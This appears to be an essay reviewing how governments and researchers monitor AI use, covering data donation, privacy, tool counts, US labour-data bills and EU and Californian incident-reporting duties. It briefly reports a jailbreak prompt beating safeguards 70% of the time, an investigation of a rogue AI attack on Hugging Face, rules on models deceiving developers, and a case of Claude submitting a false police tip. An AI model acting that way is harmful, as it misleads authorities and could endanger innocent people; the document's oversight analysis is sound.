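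Data donation has worked on a modest scale. The WildChat researchers offered free use of paid models in return for users' conversations. They found that a publicly known prompt for getting round the model's safeguards worked 70% of the time users tried it. But a company can obstruct such projects. Facebook shut down a New York University tool through which volunteers shared the political advertisements they saw, citing its agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the agreement did not forbid the tool. Nicholas therefore wants lawmakers to protect researchers who collect data with users' permission.

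The Hugging Face investigation is the best recent evidence for voluntary access. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR (2026) says the broader data greatly strengthened its report, an earlier version of which had noted gaps. Yet Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things. Redwood Research called the exercise an excellent precedent, but it will be one only if the next company agrees to follow it.

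### Reasons for the state to see less

Governments seemed best placed to lead because they can compel companies to hand over data, but that power is also the best reason to keep some data from them. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, sex lives and employers. A company that reads these conversations can close someone's account, but a government can also prosecute, deport or dismiss them. Even if a well-meaning government collects the records, its successor will inherit them. Nicholas adds that people who fear exposure may give up beneficial uses of AI, and incident databases would not record such losses.

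Stein and Dunlop concede that government scanning of consumers' chats limits political freedom, especially as politics becomes more authoritarian. They compare the extreme version to the much-criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages on people's phones. They also mention arguments for monitoring only businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

That restriction would keep officials out of most private chats, but Stein and Dunlop support the distinction with a doubtful claim. They say in a note that governments can gather more information about industry-focused AI because it does not directly affect people. CV screening is an industrial use, yet it directly affects applicants, and the tool's logs contain their names and work histories. The filing that the court clerk pastes into a legal assistant may describe somebody's divorce.

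It makes more sense to distinguish statistics from text. Stein and colleagues stress that most of the data they want are aggregates with no personal information, and that chat logs are the most sensitive item. The equality regulator needed one number from each company, and no official had to read a CV to get it. For chat logs, Stein and colleagues want consent or anonymisation, at least compliance with data protection law, agreements that are clear to users, and as few staff as possible with access to personal data. They also point out that companies already scan chats for misuse, mostly automatically, but this does not answer the objection that a government can do more than a company with what it finds.

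Statistics can also expose people when the numbers are small. Nicholas discusses one remedy, differential privacy, which adds random noise to a figure so that it reveals almost nothing about whether any one person is in the data. When each person adds at most one to a count, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 100,000 CVs, but it would make a count of two people whom a chatbot had encouraged to harm themselves useless. For rare and serious harms, a government will probably have to rely on individual reports, with the consent of the person or family where possible.

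This noise does not protect trade secrets. If one company supplies nearly all the legal assistants in a country, the figure for legal use is close to that company's sales figure, and an error of three requests won't hide it. Logs can be worth even more to a rival, which could use them to build a similar product at far lower cost. Nicholas cites researchers at Berkeley who adapted Meta's LLaMA model with 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, at a training cost of $300. Stein and colleagues suggest, however, that publishing limited figures on where companies use AI might encourage useful competition, which may benefit a company's customers even if the company loses by it.

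Figures on misuse could help attackers learn which safeguards work, so Stein and colleagues want coordinated sharing instead of open publication. But they also note that in other industries where governments offered companies full confidentiality, commercial interests could conflict with public safety. If outsiders can't see the figures, they can't tell whether a regulator has ignored the data, as the German drug authorities appear to have done.

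The proposal relies on model hosts, but Nicholas's plan leaves them out for separate study. Nicholas argues that surveillance by a host raises greater privacy concerns than surveillance by the application. Some of the data may also not exist, because many AI companies offer certain business customers a contract under which the company keeps none of their data. If a court had such a contract, a request for the court's logs would return nothing, though a host might still have a usage count for billing.

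### What would settle the disagreements

Hardly anyone in this debate proposes abolishing tests or letting officials read every chat. Those who put tests first and those who favour monitoring disagree about how much harm can happen before monitoring detects it. For each serious incident, investigators could record when the harm began, when someone noticed it, and whether a test before release had predicted it. The results would favour spending extra money on testing if tests had predicted most of the severe cases, and on monitoring if most came from uses that no tester had considered, except where the harm was already irreversible when someone noticed it.

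The case for leaving monitoring to companies depends on whether they publish embarrassing results. A government could test this by asking several companies for the same figure, defined the same way and covering the same period, and seeing which ones answer. An independent auditor could then check a sample against the logs. Prompt and accurate answers would weaken the case for a legal duty. The government would learn little about this from another study in which each company chooses its own categories.

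The privacy question is partly about values, and someone who thinks the state should never have access to private conversations need not change their mind if that access proves useful. But researchers could test part of the question. They could give one group of officials only statistics and another group statistics with donated conversations, and see whether the second group makes better decisions. They could also compare how people use chatbots before and after a reporting law takes effect. If people stopped asking about their health when the government collected only totals, even the mildest form of monitoring would do harm that Stein and colleagues have not considered.

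## What governments have tried since 2024

A government can monitor some AI use from public evidence, without reading anyone's chats or asking companies for anything. Stein tried this at Britain's AI Security Institute, in the March 2026 study that also compared companies' usage figures. The study, part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, counted the tools that people have made for AI agents.

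### Counting the tools that agents can use

A language model can write an email, but to send one it needs a tool, which is a function it can call in other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is the most common open standard for connecting models to tools. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers an agent one or more tools. A server for handling files might offer one tool for reading a file and another for editing it. Developers make many of these servers public, along with descriptions of them.

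Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Stein removed duplicates and entries that no user had starred, then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that the rest were real servers. This left 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools. The same model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or transferring money. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each sorted 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and their answers matched the model's 81% of the time.

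Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the sites from which programmers usually install such software. Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

The 65% is based on server downloads, not on what agents actually do. Stein counts one download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with one reading tool and three editing tools adds three times as much to action as to reading, even if the agent only ever reads. Thirteen servers account for 79% of downloads from NPM, so a few wrong labels could change the total. Servers published by registered companies show an even steeper rise, from 21% to 71%, but they account for more than half of all downloads, so they provide little independent check. A large shift towards action is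 still plausible, given how popular browser tools have become.

The Bank of England has an obvious interest in agents that can move money. Stein graded servers by how much they can do with payments, from showing an invoice to sending cryptocurrency directly. The number of payment-capable servers rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold. Payment capability therefore seems to have grown about as fast as everything else, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. A central bank may still reasonably care about the absolute number.

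Only 3,854 of the servers had any download data. The method misses tools that companies build for their own use, and it does not show whether anyone used a tool after downloading it. It also covers programmers better than other people. Software and IT servers made up 90% of downloads but about 80% of recorded uses on Smithery.

General-purpose tools are a more basic problem because downloads don't show what agents use them for. An agent can use the same browser tool to book a train or file a tax return. These tools' share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% during the study. Agents may also start writing their own tools as they need them, and those tools would not be published and could not be counted. In February 2026, 62% of new servers already showed signs that an AI coding agent had helped write them, up from 6% in January 2025.

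An appendix to the study compares this method with three others: searching websites and news, surveying companies, and getting usage data from AI providers. One example is a wallet that agents can use, made by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A version appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and an official one in April. Coinbase announced an agent wallet on its website in the middle of the year, and surveys of regulated firms had still not detected such wallets. However, surveys can cover private systems and be used to ask a particular bank what it does. Usage data can be tied to particular accounts if the provider will share it, although Stein expects that providers do not monitor many of the highest-stakes uses.

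Stein therefore recommends counting tools early, when officials do not yet know what to ask, and following up with interviews and usage data. This is a sensible use of the method. Counting gives a government information about integration that no company has to agree to share, but it does not measure harm, so officials cannot tell from a count of payment servers whether anybody lost money. Stein suggests that later work track agents' share of all transactions and set thresholds at which regulators should worry, which would require data from the payment system itself.

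### The American report on monitoring

Rao and colleagues' report for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST AI 800-4, also came out in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 federal officials, 26 outside experts and a group of 157, and reviewed 87 papers. Their review started from five papers, including the October 2024 proposal and the essay that preceded it, and Stein commented on a draft.

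Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. Human factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system. The other three categories cover security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts.

The monitoring that Rao and colleagues describe draws on Stein and colleagues but is mostly a different activity. They limit their scope to an AI system and the components it immediately interacts with, and exclude adoption, economic trends and indicators of social change. The report therefore doesn't cover, for example, how many courts use a model. It includes large-scale impacts only where they can be measured through properties of the system. Workshop participants asked how to define an impact. Another problem, noted in the literature, is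 that some harms are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single incident report would show them. A company could do all six kinds of monitoring without reporting anything to a government.

The report is more useful as evidence about the flow of information, which it calls immature. Participants did not know where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They asked what information companies should pass up and down the chain from model developer to application, and when. Some also raised the problems of weak incentives and trade secrets. Many participants build, host or test AI systems, so the complaints about information sharing did not come only from would-be regulators. But the report collects no usage data and creates no duty to share any. It also lists who should do the monitoring as an open question, although Stein and colleagues had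 answered it in 2024.

### American data on jobs

The Labor Department has gone further in asking companies for data. "The government does not have the data," Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, said in August 2026, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The department had signed memorandums of understanding with technology companies, and Sonderling named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. The findings are to be public. HR Brew's *DOL to tap Big Tech and others for AI workplace data* recounts that economists had urged the department to make such data a top priority in an open letter the previous autumn.

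This is close to the voluntary data feed that Stein and colleagues suggested. It is part of a research hub that President Trump's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reported that the Department of Labor wanted to combine official statistics with private data that many of the participating companies had never shared before. The department's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data and insights. Besides AI developers, they include Walmart, the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn, and the payroll company UKG, so the department could in principle compare AI use with hiring.

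Which companies are missing matters as much. The Foundation for American Innovation had proposed in *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* that the hub agree standards for anonymised usage statistics with leading developers, and named six as examples. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google are among the founding partners, but Anthropic and xAI are not. The Conference Board, a business membership organisation, warned in its May 2026 *Policy Backgrounder* that companies that volunteer may not represent the economy, and that those where AI has had awkward effects on staff may decline to take part.

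U.S. senators have introduced several bills that would write data collection into law. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* would set up a permanent system for voluntary data sharing. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, would rely on federal surveys. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a third bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, and The Conference Board describes a fourth, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act.

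| Bill | Information | Who would supply it | Is it compulsory? | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | Totals of AI use by task, place and age group, and changes over time | AI providers and their business customers | No | 30 April 2026 |
| AI DATA Act (S. 4742) | AI adoption, hiring, layoffs, earnings and use of time | Businesses and workers who answer surveys | Agencies must ask the AI questions | 10 June 2026 |
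| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI adoption, and whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Employers | Only for mass layoffs | December 2025 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | Layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining substantially due to AI | Employers and other covered bodies | Yes | Autumn 2025 |

The Senate referred the first two bills to its labor committee on the day each was introduced, and a subcommittee discussed the PREPARE Act in July 2026. Any of the four that has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

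The Workforce Transparency Act looks closest to the 2024 proposal because it concerns records that AI companies already hold, but its safeguards would make those records much less informative. Companies could submit only data at least 91 days old. They could not include anything that identifies an employer or that they have promised customers to keep confidential. The department would pool the submissions in a public database without attributing any figure to a particular company. No federal agency could draw an adverse inference from a company's refusal to take part, but a company that took part and knowingly misrepresented its data could face a court order.

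These terms are defensible for a study of the labour market. An economist who wants to know whether people in Ohio increasingly use AI for translation does not need to know whose AI they use. But the equality regulator with complaints about two CV-screening tools needs a separate figure for each, which these terms would not provide. The bill might not cover the tools at all, because it excludes systems designed for a narrow technical function. It also does not list industry among its breakdowns, so it might not show how much AI is used in courts. The 91-day rule is also odd, because one of the main complaints about official statistics is that they are slow.

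The AI DATA Act would rely on government surveys rather than on AI companies. According to the sponsor's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026), the Census Bureau would have to include questions about AI in its survey of businesses every quarter for ten years. The bill would also give a firmer legal basis to three existing surveys, which cover job turnover, how people use their time, and their careers. The Labor and Commerce departments would combine the results in an annual report.

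A survey can reach firms that would never volunteer for a partnership. But whoever fills in the form may not know what AI tools the staff are using, which is also a problem when a justice ministry asks its courts about AI. Falling participation is another weakness, and Axios describes response rates to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys as plummeting.

At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, offered the best idea for linking the data. She asked Congress to connect each firm's survey answers to its hiring and wages, so that researchers could compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. This would link data on use to data on effects, which is part of what Stein and colleagues meant by interconnection. It would not establish what caused any difference between the firms. Palagashvili cautioned that although hiring of young workers has slowed in the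 fields most exposed to AI, some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative models came out.

The PREPARE Act's rule on layoffs would leave employers to judge whether AI was the cause. A company that wants to impress investors might credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway, while another might blame a reorganisation for cuts that AI caused. None of these efforts closely ties evidence to a remedy. The Labor Department wants its findings to guide training and education policy, but its plans do not specify any result that would trigger a particular programme.

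Stein and colleagues expected governments to act as neutral parties, and the labour data are a hard test of that. In August 2025 Trump fired the commissioner of labor statistics, accusing her without evidence of rigging the figures. Sonderling, whose department will publish the findings on AI, shares the administration's doubts that AI will cause widespread job losses. The Senate has since confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime economist at the bureau, as commissioner, which may help, but letting outside researchers check the underlying data would help more.

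### Duties to report incidents

The labour projects start with how AI is used and provide little information about harm. Europe and California require companies to report certain harms. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to authorities in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action.

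On paper, the EU's AI Act comes closer to linking use, harm and remedy than anything the US or UK has tried. It lists recruitment tools as high-risk and counts breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents. The developer of a biased CV screener could therefore have to track its performance, report the discrimination and fix it. But the developer would keep the monitoring data unless an authority used its powers to get them, so officials would have to request the data before they could compare two tools.

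The Act's original timetable applied both articles from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules they depend on, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. If the rules were delayed that long, the developer of a CV screener would have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

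California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It covers developers of the largest models and a short list of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

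Probably none of these duties would have covered one recent incident. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic detected and reported it about two months later. The police had marked the tip as spam.

Article 73 would not have applied, because the incident took place outside the EU and a general-purpose model filling in a web form is not obviously a high-risk system. The tip went into a spam folder and does not seem to have caused the kind of serious harm that Articles 55 and 73 cover. Nobody was hurt, so it also falls well short of SB 53's list. But if detectives had believed the tip, they might have questioned an innocent person, and Anthropic would have been no quicker to notice.

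Lowering the threshold for a report would not have fixed the delay either. Both the European and the Californian deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so a company that takes two months to find one can still report it on time. A rule aimed at this case would have to make developers check what their models do on other people's websites, including during tests and internal use. It would also have to make them tell whoever runs the website, because a report to California's Office of Emergency Services would not have warned a detective in Philadelphia.
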